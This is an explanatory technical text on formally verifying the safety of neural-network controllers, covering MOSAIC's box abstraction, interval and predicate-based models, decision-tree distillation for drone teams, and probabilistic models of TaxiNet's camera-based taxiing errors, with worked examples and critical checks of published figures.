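MOSAIC takes three inputs: the network, which maps each state to one action; a function that gives the next state for each state and action; and a fault model, which gives the probability that the machine does something other than the chosen action. A fault might drop the action or execute it twice. Faults are the only source of randomness here, because the network and the physics are both deterministic.

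Checking a single starting state requires no abstraction. If every action executes either once or twice, seven steps allow at most 2⁷ = 128 runs, and a program can list them all. But a pole may start at any angle and speed within some range, which gives infinitely many starting states. Gross and Spieker's construction queries the network in each reachable state, so it would never finish. MOSAIC instead works with boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

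An example simple enough to follow by hand is a cart on a track, whose only variable is its position x, in metres. The controller moves the cart one metre to the right if x is below 8.5 and one metre to the left otherwise, and each move happens twice with probability 0.2. Positions of 10.25 and above are hazards. The cart may start anywhere between 8 and 9.

MOSAIC first uses a form of branch and bound to find where in the box the network picks each action. The boundary in this example is obviously 8.5, but a trained network's boundaries depend on thousands of weights. For each action, MOSAIC adds a final layer whose output is negative in states where the network picks that action and positive elsewhere. It then computes lower and upper bounds on this output over the whole box. If both bounds are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it never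 picks the action there. If zero lies between them, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

The limits come from a simplified model of the network's ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If the input to a unit ranges from l to u, with zero in between, the method allows any output that is at least 0, at least the input, and at most the value on the straight line from 0 at l to u at u. For inputs from −1 to 3, an input of 0 could produce any output up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. This overestimate shrinks as the boxes get smaller, so splitting them settles the network's action in most of the state space. Slivers along the decision boundary may remain unsettled when the search reaches its precision limit. To keep the result sound, an analyst has to count each sliver under every action that the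 network might pick there.

The next step is to compute where each part of the box can go. Interval arithmetic applies the equations of motion to the limits of the box and returns a new box that is certain to contain every successor. For the cart, this gives:

| Part of the box [8, 9] | Move happens once (0.8) | Move happens twice (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| below 8.5: move right | 9 to 9.5 | 10 to 10.5, counted as hazard |
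| 8.5 and above: move left | 7.5 to 8 | 6.5 to 7 |

The box from 10 to 10.5 is only partly hazardous, but MOSAIC labels any box containing a hazardous state as a hazard. Each row of the table becomes a choice in the MDP. These choices represent the analyst's uncertainty about where in the box the cart is, not decisions by the controller, whose action is fixed in every state. MOSAIC repeats the procedure for each new box until it has covered H steps or reached a hazard. PRISM then computes the maximum probability of reaching a hazard.

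The maximum is 20% for H = 1 and 32.8% for H = 3. It is higher for H = 3 because a cart in the lower half that moves right once and then left once returns to where it started and faces the same 20% again, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.328.

### Why the maximum is a sound upper bound

The MDP's maximum hazard probability from a box is at least the true hazard probability from every state in that box. Bacci and Parker prove this by induction on the number of steps left.

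With no steps left, the true probability is 1 if the state is a hazard and 0 otherwise. A box that contains a hazard has the hazard label, so its value is also 1. Now suppose the claim holds with k − 1 steps left, and take a state s with k steps left. If the box containing s has the hazard label, its value is 1, so it cannot be too low. Otherwise, s lies in one of the parts into which MOSAIC divided the box, and the network outputs the same action throughout that part. Each fault outcome takes s to a new state in the matching successor box, whose value is, by assumption, at least the true hazard probability from that state. The fault probabilities are the same in the model and in reality, so the weighted sum for this part is at least the true probability from s. The MDP takes the maximum over all parts, so the value of the box is also at least the true probability from s.

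The proof uses no data and assumes nothing about how often the system starts in each state, but it does rely on the equations of motion and the fault probabilities being right. A bound computed with independent faults at 20% does not apply to a real motor that repeats commands 30% of the time or tends to repeat several in a row.

The bound can also be far too high, partly because boxes that are only partly safe are labelled as hazards. Boxes also represent combinations of variables badly. Suppose a position and a speed both start between 0 and 1, and the speed is added to the position at each step. After one step, the position lies between 0 and 2, so the new box includes a position of 2 with a speed of 0, which no run can reach. After seven steps, the box has eight times the area of the set of states the system can be in. The extra area may overlap a hazard or a region where the network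 acts differently.

The third reason is that the MDP can combine unfavorable outcomes from different starting states. For example, the left half of a box might reach a hazard only if the action executes once, and the right half only if it executes twice. The true hazard probability is then 0.8 from the left half and 0.2 from the right. If the network picks the same action in both halves, MOSAIC moves them together and both successor boxes overlap a hazard, so the bound is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

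Refinement reduces all three errors by making the boxes smaller. The user sets a limit on acceptable risk, and MOSAIC splits each starting box whose bound exceeds it, then rebuilds the part of the MDP that follows from that box. For the cart, the first split gives a bound of 0 for starts from 8.5 to 9. Splitting the lower half at 8.25 does the same for starts below that point, since a double move from there ends short of 10.25. The one-step bound of 20% remains only between 8.25 and 8.5, where further splitting cannot reduce it because the true risk is 20%. MOSAIC stops when no starting box has a bound above the limit or when the boxes have shrunk to a preset size. A high bound on a box of that size may still be an artefact of the abstraction.

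### Seven steps of pole balancing

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of environments for reinforcement learning. In the pendulum task, a pole pivots around one end, and the controller pushes it to try to keep it upright. The state has two variables, the pole's angle and its angular velocity. In the cart-pole task, the pole stands on a moving cart, and the state also includes the cart's position and speed, making four variables. The networks had three layers of 64 units, and training ran for 6,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In both tasks, each action had a 0.2 probability of executing twice.

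The tests covered a horizon of seven steps. The MDP for the pendulum had about 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 refinements. The MDP for the cart-pole had up to about 75,000 states. The computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole on a four-core desktop computer with 64 GB of memory.

For the pendulum, MOSAIC maps the starting angles and velocities and gives each region an upper bound on the probability of failure. After refinement, the bound is zero on one side of the map, so no pattern of repeated actions can make the pole fail from there within seven steps. Refinement also revealed safe regions that the first map had missed. For the cart-pole, large parts of the starting space have bounds close to zero. Since MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, the maps do not show how much of the remaining risk is real.

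Seven steps is 0.7% of a full training episode. Bacci and Parker do not state how much time each physics update covers, but the standard Gym code uses 0.02 seconds for the cart-pole and 0.05 seconds for the pendulum. With those values, seven steps would last 0.14 and 0.35 seconds, or twice as long if every action repeated, because a repeated action updates the physics twice within one step. The tests therefore check whether the controller drops the pole almost immediately.

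Bounds over short horizons can sometimes be combined into a bound over a longer one. Suppose the probability of reaching a hazard within seven steps is at most q from every state in some region, and every run that starts there and survives seven steps ends there too. Since 143 blocks of seven steps cover 1,000 steps, the hazard probability over 1,000 steps from that region is at most 143q. An analyst would have to prove that surviving runs do end inside the region, and Bacci and Parker do not attempt this. Without such a proof, a controller with a bound of zero over seven steps could still be certain to fail on the eighth.

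### Policies that choose at random

MOSAIC requires a network that picks one action in each state. A policy that gives each action a probability is harder to handle because these probabilities can vary within a box. If the probability of pushing left rises smoothly from 0.3 on one side of a box to 0.6 on the other, the box can't be divided into finitely many parts that each have a constant probability.

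*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) replaces the MDP with an interval MDP, using computed lower and upper limits on each action's probability in a region. The worst-case calculation from the first section then gives a sound upper bound on the hazard probability. The environment in this version is deterministic, with no faults, so the policy is the only source of randomness.

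The method finds the limits by describing the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. A solver finds the highest and lowest value of each output in the region. The network turns its outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so an action's probability is highest when its output is highest and the others are lowest. With two actions whose outputs both range from 0 to 1, the limits are 27% and 73%. The limits are safe, but they may be wider than necessary because the extreme outputs might not occur in the same state.

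The method keeps splitting a region until the gap between its probability limits is below a chosen value, here called the permitted gap. To choose each cut, it samples 1,000 points in the region and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Regions can also have shapes other than boxes, such as octagons, whose diagonal sides can express that a high position goes together with a high speed. An optional shortcut merges a new region into an earlier one that fully contains it, which saves time but may loosen the bound.

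The 2022 tests used three tasks. A paddle has to keep a ball bouncing, a car has to avoid running into the car ahead, and a pendulum has to stay upright. Some of the results were:

| Task | Steps | Shape | Permitted gap | Merging | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 63% | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 0.6% | 91 |
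| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0% | 33 |
| Car | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 62% | 29 |
| Car | 7 | boxes | 0.33 | yes | 8.4% | 85 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 3.1% | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 5.7% | 71 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball policy is safe over 20 steps, yet the fastest run with boxes gave a bound of 63%. All the bounds in the table are valid, so the lowest one for each task is the one to use, and the others reflect only how coarse the abstraction was. More general shapes did not always give lower bounds. For the car policy, Bacci and Parker chose the directions of the regions' sides to match the policy, but these regions gave a bound of 47% in a setting where boxes gave 8.4%. They suspect that these regions grouped large areas of the state space that eventually overlapped the hazard.

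Most horizons in the table are the longest the method could handle within three hours. The car task shows how much a short horizon can leave out. The car in front travels at 28 metres a second, and the controlled car may start three metres behind it or travel at 32 metres a second. If the start set includes both at once, the gap initially closes at 4 metres a second. The controlled car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so after t seconds the gap is at most 3 − 4t + t²/2 metres, which reaches zero after 0.84 seconds whatever the policy does. The hazard probability from that start is then 1 for any horizon longer than 0.84 seconds, and a bound of 3.1% is possible only because the seven steps end sooner.

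### Longer horizons and lower bounds

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this work by changing how the policy learns. Before training, the method, from East China Normal University, divides the continuous state space into a finite number of regions called decision units. The network learns to act on these units instead of exact states, so all states in a unit have the same action probabilities, and a single query to the network returns them. The verifier does not need to solve an optimisation problem for each region, and it can reuse the units as abstract states, which slows the model's growth.

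Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the leading earlier method, with less computation. The policy must have been trained this way from the start, so an engineer cannot use the method to check an existing ordinary network. A controller that acts on units of the state space also cannot respond to differences within a unit. Two states in the same unit may get the same push and still end up in different units, so the verifier has to over-approximate where they go.

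An upper bound of 60% may mean that the policy is dangerous or that the abstraction is coarse, so an engineer who has only that bound does not know whether to retrain the network or buy a faster computer. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) also compute a lower bound in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

The abstract states come from predicates, conditions such as x + y ≤ 1 that are true or false in each concrete state. Concrete states that agree on every predicate share an abstract state. The program starts with a single predicate, whether a state is unsafe, and adds more as needed. In each round, it computes the maximum hazard probability in the abstract model. If this is no higher than the user's limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program collects abstract paths to the hazard, the most probable first, until their total probability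 exceeds the limit. It then checks whether the real policy can follow these paths from one common starting state.

If a single starting state can lead to all the paths, their total probability is a proven lower bound, and the policy is unsafe for that limit. If not, the abstract model has grouped together states that behave differently, and the program adds a predicate to separate them. Requiring a common starting state deals with the third source of error in MOSAIC. Each path may be real on its own, but their probabilities can be added only if they share a starting state. The program raises or lowers the limit from round to round to narrow the range between the two bounds.

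The method works on planning tasks with whole-number variables, not on poles and pendulums. In Blocksworld, a policy stacks blocks that sometimes fall onto the table, and too many blocks on the table is a hazard. In Puzzle, a sliding tile may slip into a forbidden position, and in Transport, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. For a four-block policy with layers of 16 units, the program bounded the hazard probability between 37% and 41% in 18 seconds. With layers of 64 units, it took about two hours to bound it between 17% and 19%.

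The program finished 16 of 32 tests within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In ten of those 16, it proved that the hazard probability is at least 95%, which no upper bound could have shown. Among the unfinished tests, five had ranges narrower than 30 percentage points, but ten produced only a range of 10% to 100%, including all four Transport tests. General-purpose model checkers did much worse when Vinzent and colleagues wrote the network into the model as ordinary transitions. Across all the tools and settings they tried, a single Storm setting finished one test, and no other finished any.

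These results have no step limit. A run that reaches a hazard within H steps also reaches it without a limit, so the 19% upper bound holds for every H. The 17% lower bound may not hold for a given H, because the hazards may occur after step H. The results are for the worst permitted start and, where the rules allow several outcomes without giving probabilities, the worst of those outcomes.

### Drones on a grid: a model of a model

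Covering hundreds of steps is much easier without the guarantee. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies teams of drones on a 20-by-20 grid. The drones must reach three stationary targets within 200 steps without colliding. Each drone can see only two cells away but receives messages from drones within eight cells, and training determines what the messages mean. The rules of the grid are known and deterministic, as in MOSAIC, but the model checker does not analyse the networks.

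A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, replaces each network. The tree is fitted to 100,000 examples of what the network did. For teams of five drones, its action matches the network's in 97.9% of new examples. The questions use quantities such as the distance to the nearest target, which PRISM can calculate from the cells the drones occupy. To allow for the tree's mistakes, the PRISM model sometimes replaces its action with a random one, and does so more often at endpoints of the tree where the examples contained different actions.

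Five drones have too many joint states for one model, so Farooq and Iqbal build a model for each of the ten pairs and add up the collision probabilities. If those ten probabilities are correct, the sum can overstate the risk of any collision but not understate it. In each pair's model, they estimate the behaviour of the other three drones from counts in 1,000 simulated episodes, sorted into 48 types of situation. These counts produce learned rows like those in the previous section, with the same problems of merging and sparse data.

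The five-drone check took 52 minutes. The collision probability over an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated 10,000 episodes with the original networks:

| Property | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team reaches all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

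The paper says in one place that the safety estimates are within 0.5 percentage points of the networks' behaviour, but its table contains a difference of 0.6. It also says the safety differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Each difference is in fact larger than the margin printed beside it, some slightly and others clearly, so the differences are small but not just sampling noise.

### What the average over starts can hide

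All of these figures are averages over starting positions drawn uniformly from the grid. If the drones' positions were drawn independently, two of the five would start in the same cell in 2.5% of episodes, about eight times the reported collision probability of 0.3%. The reported figure must therefore exclude shared starting cells or ignore collisions at step 0.

An average collision risk of 0.3% could mean that a collision is certain from 0.3% of the starts, or that the risk is 30% from 1% of them, with no risk from the rest. The cart on the track is a smaller example of the same problem. Its one-step hazard probability is 20% for starts between 8.25 and 8.5 and zero for the rest, so the average over uniform starts is 5%. A requirement of "at most 10%" would hold on average, but a map of bounds like MOSAIC's would show the exact quarter of the range where it fails.

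For the drones, the dangerous starts may be the ones that are common in practice. Suppose a team always takes off from a pad of five by five cells in one corner. With uniform starts in separate cells, all five drones begin on that pad in about one episode in 1.6 million. Even if every such episode ended in a collision, the average would rise by less than 0.0001 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly include none of them. The tree is also least reliable when drones are close together. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of its disagreements with the network occur where a drone has at least three others within message range. They acknowledge that their results don't cover clustered starts, and their tool lets users check a different start distribution without fitting new trees.

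A map by start region gives no overall collision rate unless the analyst adds a start distribution, and a region may look dangerous only because its boxes are too large. The map would also be far harder to compute here. MOSAIC took 30 minutes for seven steps of a system with four variables, and the positions of five drones alone require ten.

### Why agreement with simulation is not a bound

The simulation can be used to estimate the networks' collision probability without the tree or PRISM. If 20 of 10,000 independent episodes ended in a collision, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that probability is about 0.12% to 0.31%. The interval applies only to uniform starts and 200 steps, and the agreement in the table is not evidence about other starts, such as takeoff from a pad. Two averages can match even if the tree model overestimates the risk in one part of the grid and underestimates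 it in another.

The method also does not guarantee that its errors will overstate the risk rather than understate it. A tree can pick a safer action than the network does, and counts from 1,000 episodes can miss a dangerous manoeuvre by another drone. The tree model overstated the risk in all three safety rows of the table, but Farooq and Iqbal explicitly do not claim that it always will. In MOSAIC, by contrast, every simplification can only raise the computed risk.

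They do derive a worst-case bound, which adds the product of the horizon and the disagreement rate to the tree's hazard probability. With 200 steps and a rate of 2.1%, this product is 4.2. The bound therefore exceeds 1, the largest possible probability, and they call it vacuous. It assumes that every disagreement could cause a collision. The sharper formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, would still allow an error of 98.6 percentage points. Their other worst-case estimate concerns the counted behaviour of nearby drones. For teams of seven, they allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 in total, and conclude that the collision probability stays below the 1% limit. However, adding this error to the 0.41% they report for such teams gives 2.09%, which is above the limit.

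Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing the estimated probabilities with 99% confidence intervals and using PRISM to compute the worst case. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The intervals would account for the limited number of simulated episodes, but not for differences between situations that share one of the 48 types.

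## An aircraft that steers by camera: a model of perception errors

The controllers in the previous section received their exact positions and speeds. An aircraft that steers by camera has to estimate its position from images, and no equation gives the probability of a wrong estimate. But analysts can measure how often the estimates are wrong and use those frequencies as transition probabilities.

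TaxiNet is a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The two hazards are being more than 8 metres from the centre line, which means leaving the taxiway, and pointing more than 35° away from the line, which makes the aircraft hard to manoeuvre.

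### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

Bacci and Parker's method for pole balancing works out what a network does everywhere in a box of positions and speeds. TaxiNet's input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and a range of positions does not correspond to any simple range of images. The image at a given position also varies with the light, the weather and the state of the camera. To model this directly, an analyst would need a mathematical description of every scene the camera might record, and would then have to work out the 24-layer network's output for all of them.

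Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid both tasks by treating the camera and the network as one random component. It takes the true position and returns an estimated position. They divide the 16-metre width into five bands of 3.2 metres and the range of headings into three bands of about 23°, which they label here as straight, left and right. They then run TaxiNet on 11,108 test images with known positions and count how often each true band leads to each estimated band. Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. For the heading, the result is:

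| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, and the analyst needs only the network's outputs to fill it in. TaxiNet recognises a left heading almost every time but a right heading only about half the time, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position.

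The extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), also contains the table for distance. One distance band has 398 images, of which TaxiNet classed 101 correctly, 145 as one wrong band and 152 as another. The probabilities in its row of the model are therefore 25.4%, 36.4% and 38.2%, so for an aircraft in this band, each of the two wrong estimates is more likely than the right one. TaxiNet's overall accuracy is 69.99% for heading and 62.39% for distance. The distance figure barely reflects the errors in this band, which contains only 3.6% of the images. If TaxiNet had misclassified all 398, the figure would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

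The rest of the model is a simple discrete controller and a discrete description of how the aircraft moves, which together with the perception errors form a Markov chain. In each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true position, the controller picks an action based on the estimate, and the action changes the true position. The chain can reach the hazard even though no test image shows an aircraft off the taxiway and TaxiNet cannot output such an estimate, because under the rules of motion an aircraft that steers outwards from an outer band leaves the taxiway. The missing-hazard problem of purely counted models therefore does not arise in the same form.

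### The queries and their results

The two hazard queries in PRISM are `P=? [ F (cte=-1) ]` and `P=? [ F (he=-1) ]`, where `cte` is the distance band, `he` is the heading band and −1 marks a value beyond the limit. A constant N in the model ends each run, so the results are bounded-horizon probabilities even though neither query contains a step bound. In the published code, N = 4, which allows three moves. Every run starts on the centre line with a straight heading.

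Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the results as curves and do not print the values. Applying the backward recursion to the code in the extended version gives the following figures, where the last column includes a run-time check on the images:

| Hazard | N | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the taxiway | 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| leaves the taxiway | 30 | 21% | 14% |
| turns more than 35° | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
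| turns more than 35° | 30 | 25% | 13% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues say a short horizon is enough because a separate planner sets waypoints along the route and this system only steers from one waypoint to the next. But a taxi route has several such legs. If each leg took 30 steps and began exactly on the centre line, the aircraft would have a 51% chance of leaving the taxiway over three legs. The risk could be higher if each leg began wherever the previous one ended.

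These figures do not estimate the accident rate of a real aircraft, because the bands are coarse, the controller is simplified, and Boeing was retraining the network, partly in response to the error tables. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing cared more about trends than exact probabilities, such as whether a more accurate network makes the whole system safer. They describe the analysis as average-case, not worst-case.

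### How far the confidence intervals reach

The rows are estimates, so they have sampling errors. For the distance band with 398 images, the 95% interval for the probability of a correct estimate is roughly 21% to 30%. To see how these errors affect the hazard probability, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that takes the chain with unknown probabilities and the counts behind each row, and returns a confidence interval for the query's answer. They computed intervals for N = 4 at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The upper limits are at most 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far, since the charts' axes end at those values.

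FACT could not compute intervals for a longer horizon within two hours, even though PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds for the ordinary query at N = 30. The intervals therefore cover only the three-move query, not the much larger probabilities at N = 30.

The FACT analysis also treats every misreading that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, TaxiNet classed none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but by the rule of thumb from the aisle example, the true rate of this error could still be about 0.14%.

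The test images must also be independent. If they come from video, neighbouring frames may be nearly identical. If the 398 images were 40 groups of about ten near-copies, they would provide only 40 separate observations, and the interval for a correct estimate would be about 13% to 41%.

### What the run-time check does with bad images

The check is meant to recognise images that TaxiNet will misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from the network that link the activity of certain neurons to errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. One rule sets limits on the values of seven neurons. During operation, the system compares the neurons' values with the rules for every image, which takes little extra computation.

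Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 pass the check and 1,983 (17.9%) fail. When an image fails, the system discards it and takes another. If M images in a row fail, it stops and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot. The model's new rows are based only on the passing images. TaxiNet is more accurate on these, so the hazard probabilities fall to the values in the last column of the table.

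A third query, `P=? [ F (v=0 & i=M) ]`, gives the probability that the system stops in this way. The extended version sets M to 10. If each new image independently has a 17.9% chance of failing, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in 30 million, so the system would almost never hand over control. But ten images taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene, so if low sun caused the first failure, it will probably cause the next nine too. In the extreme case where retaking an image never helps, the system would hand over control in 17.9% of its attempts to read its position.

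The aircraft in the model also stands still during retries, since its position changes only after an image passes the check. A real aircraft would keep rolling. The check may well make taxiing safer, but the size of the improvement in the table depends on new images being independent of the old ones and arriving without delay.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The whole chain makes the same independence assumption. At each step, the model draws a new estimate from the row for the current position, as if the camera had photographed a random scene. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time, and they leave changing conditions to future research. However, glare could last for an entire run even if the overall distribution is fixed.

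Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway if TaxiNet misreads three frames in a row, and that the error table gives a 20% chance of a misreading at every position. With independent errors, the hazard probability is 0.2³ = 0.8%. Now suppose that the errors come mostly from glare, which is present throughout a quarter of all runs and absent from the rest:

| | Glare (25% of runs) | No glare (75% of runs) | All runs |
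|---|---|---|---|
| one frame misread | 65% | 5% | 20% |
| three frames in a row misread | 27.5% | 0.01% | 6.9% |

If a quarter of the test images at each position have glare, the error table is the same as before, with 20% in every row, but the hazard probability is nearly nine times as high. A persistent shadow would have the same effect.

As in the aisle, the model merges two states that need different rows: a position with glare and the same position without it. Recordings of whole runs would reveal the difference. In the glare example, the frame after a misread one has a 54% chance of being misread too, instead of 20%, because the first error makes glare likely in that run.

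For the real model, most of the 0.9% at N = 4 comes from a single chain of three outward moves, with probabilities of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172. Their product, 0.91%, is the probability of the chain only if the errors are independent. If lasting conditions link the errors, the chain could occur in anywhere from 0% to 17.2% of runs with the same three probabilities, since it cannot be more likely than its least likely move.

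Persistence can also lower the risk. If a single misread frame were enough to cause an accident, the hazard probability would be 48.8% with three independent frames but 34.6% in the glare example, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer runs. Ignoring persistence is dangerous when the aircraft can recover from one bad estimate but not from several.

### Separate tables for bright and dark images

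Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. If these are the same images that gave 69.99% overall, about 43% of them are bright.

They built a separate error table for each kind of lighting. Their tables also count distance and heading together, whereas the 2023 model draws the two estimates independently. In the dark table, an aircraft on the centre line with a straight heading is classed as turned left in 621 images and classed correctly in only 499. The controller then often corrects a turn the aircraft has not made. In the bright table, the corresponding counts are 44 and 964.

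Watson and colleagues computed the probability of reaching either hazard in 40 steps, made up of two blocks of 20 with constant lighting in each. They did not fix the start distribution. Instead, they required at least 90% of runs to begin in a given region and allowed the remaining 10% to begin anywhere, then found the worst distribution that meets this condition:

| Lighting | Centred and straight | Near the centre, any heading | Far right, any heading |
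|---|---|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| redrawn at every step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The last row, which corresponds to the 2023 assumption, gives a hazard probability of 30.7% for runs that mostly start centred and straight. An aircraft that starts this way has a hazard probability of 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark, so the single table overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark.

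The average over both kinds of lighting changes far less. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the overall hazard probability would be at most 33%, compared with 30.7% when lighting is redrawn. Over 40 steps, a hazard is likely enough in the dark that a run doesn't need an unusual streak of errors to reach one, so persistent lighting affects the average less than in the three-frame example and mainly changes which runs fail. The model still treats errors within each lighting condition as independent, so it does not account for a patch of glare on a bright day.

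The 3.0% for bright runs comes mostly from the small share of bad starts. A worst-case average in the last column is 21.5%, so some starting position must have a hazard probability at least that high. If 10% of the runs start there, they contribute at least 2.15 percentage points to the 3.0%. The other 90%, which start centred and straight, can then have a hazard probability of at most about 1%.

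Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. They look for a condition on the distribution of positions such that, if it holds at the start of a 20-step block, the hazard probability during the block is at most ε under either lighting, and the condition holds again at the end for the runs that survive. If such a condition holds at the start of the first block, the hazard probability after k blocks is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. When every block is bright, they prove this with ε = 1%, so the hazard probability over 100 steps is at most 4.9%. When bright and dark blocks can come in any order, they need ε = 30.6%, and the bound rises to 84%. Both bounds hold only for the model and its tables.

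### Intervals instead of single probabilities

The error tables describe the conditions in which the test images were taken. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace the single probabilities with intervals and add a test of whether the resulting model still fits data from a new environment.

The method divides the system's states into tiles and collects the perception system's estimates in each one. For every estimate that occurs, it computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability. It divides α among the possible estimates so that the intervals for one tile all hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − α. For the TaxiNet band with 398 images and five possible estimates, α = 0.05 would widen the interval for a correct estimate to about 20% to 31%. The known controller and equations of motion then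 determine which tiles can follow each combination of a true and an estimated position. PRISM computes the lowest probability of success for the resulting interval MDP, over all choices and all probabilities within the intervals.

The guarantee is that, with confidence at least 1 − α over the random training data, a run of the real system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the upper bound the model checker computes for the hazard probability. The guarantee covers properties that a run can satisfy within a finite number of steps, such as reaching a goal without a collision, and it applies only in the environment that produced the data.

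Peper and colleagues prove this assuming that the interval MDP contains the real system's behaviour, but their algorithms do not fully ensure that it does. The guarantee requires the intervals of all tiles to be correct at once, but the published algorithm does not divide α among the tiles. With 576 tiles at 95% confidence each, up to 29 could be wrong on average, although Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative and the real number should be lower. The algorithm also gives no interval to estimates that never occurred in a tile. It checks where a tile can lead by computing the motion from its corners, which may miss a point inside the tile where a neural controller would output a different action. In their experiments, the interval MDP did contain all the real runs they compared it with.

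The main test simulates an agent that moves across a 12-by-12 square from (0, 0) to a waypoint at (10, 10). The agent knows its own position but gets noisy estimates of the waypoint's. A run succeeds if the agent comes within 2 units of the waypoint in 100 steps without touching the barriers at the far edges. With 200 estimates for each of the 576 tiles and α = 0.05, the guaranteed success probability is 69.1% from (0, 0) and 84.3% from (7.5, 7.5). Every run succeeded in four sets of 1,000 simulated runs in the unchanged environment, so the 30.9% bound on the failure probability from (0, 0) is very cautious.

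The guarantee also depends heavily on the tile size. With α unchanged, it was 3.6% for tiles 1 unit wide, 6.7% for tiles of 0.8, 69.5% for tiles of 0.75 and 99.98% for tiles of 0.5. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 69.1% for tiles of the same size, or with the lower limit of 58.4% reported with the tests in new environments, and Peper and colleagues do not explain the differences.

In the second test, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images for each, the method guarantees that the car reaches the top within 200 steps with a probability of 99.91% from two reported starting states. In both, the car is already on the slope and moving at or close to its top speed, so it needs only a few steps. In the standard version of the task, the car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley,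 and the paper gives no guarantee for such a start.

### Judging whether a new environment fits

To test a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new runs there and count the estimates in each tile. They start from a uniform belief about the tile's row of probabilities and update it with the counts, which gives a Dirichlet distribution over possible rows. They then draw many rows from this distribution. The share that lies entirely within the old intervals is the confidence that the tile still fits the model.

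In the simplest case, each estimate is either right or wrong. Suppose the error rate in a tile is between 15% and 25% according to the training data. If the estimates for 20 of 100 new images are wrong, the confidence that the new rate lies in this range is about 79%. If 35 are wrong, it falls to about 1%. If 2 of only 10 are wrong, it is 32%, even though the observed error rate is again 20%. Low confidence can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that there is too little data.

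The second case makes the lowest confidence over all tiles unreliable, because some tiles rarely appear in new runs. Peper and colleagues use the median instead. They tested it on the waypoint task by adding a constant offset to the position estimates:

| Environment | Successful runs | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
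| offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

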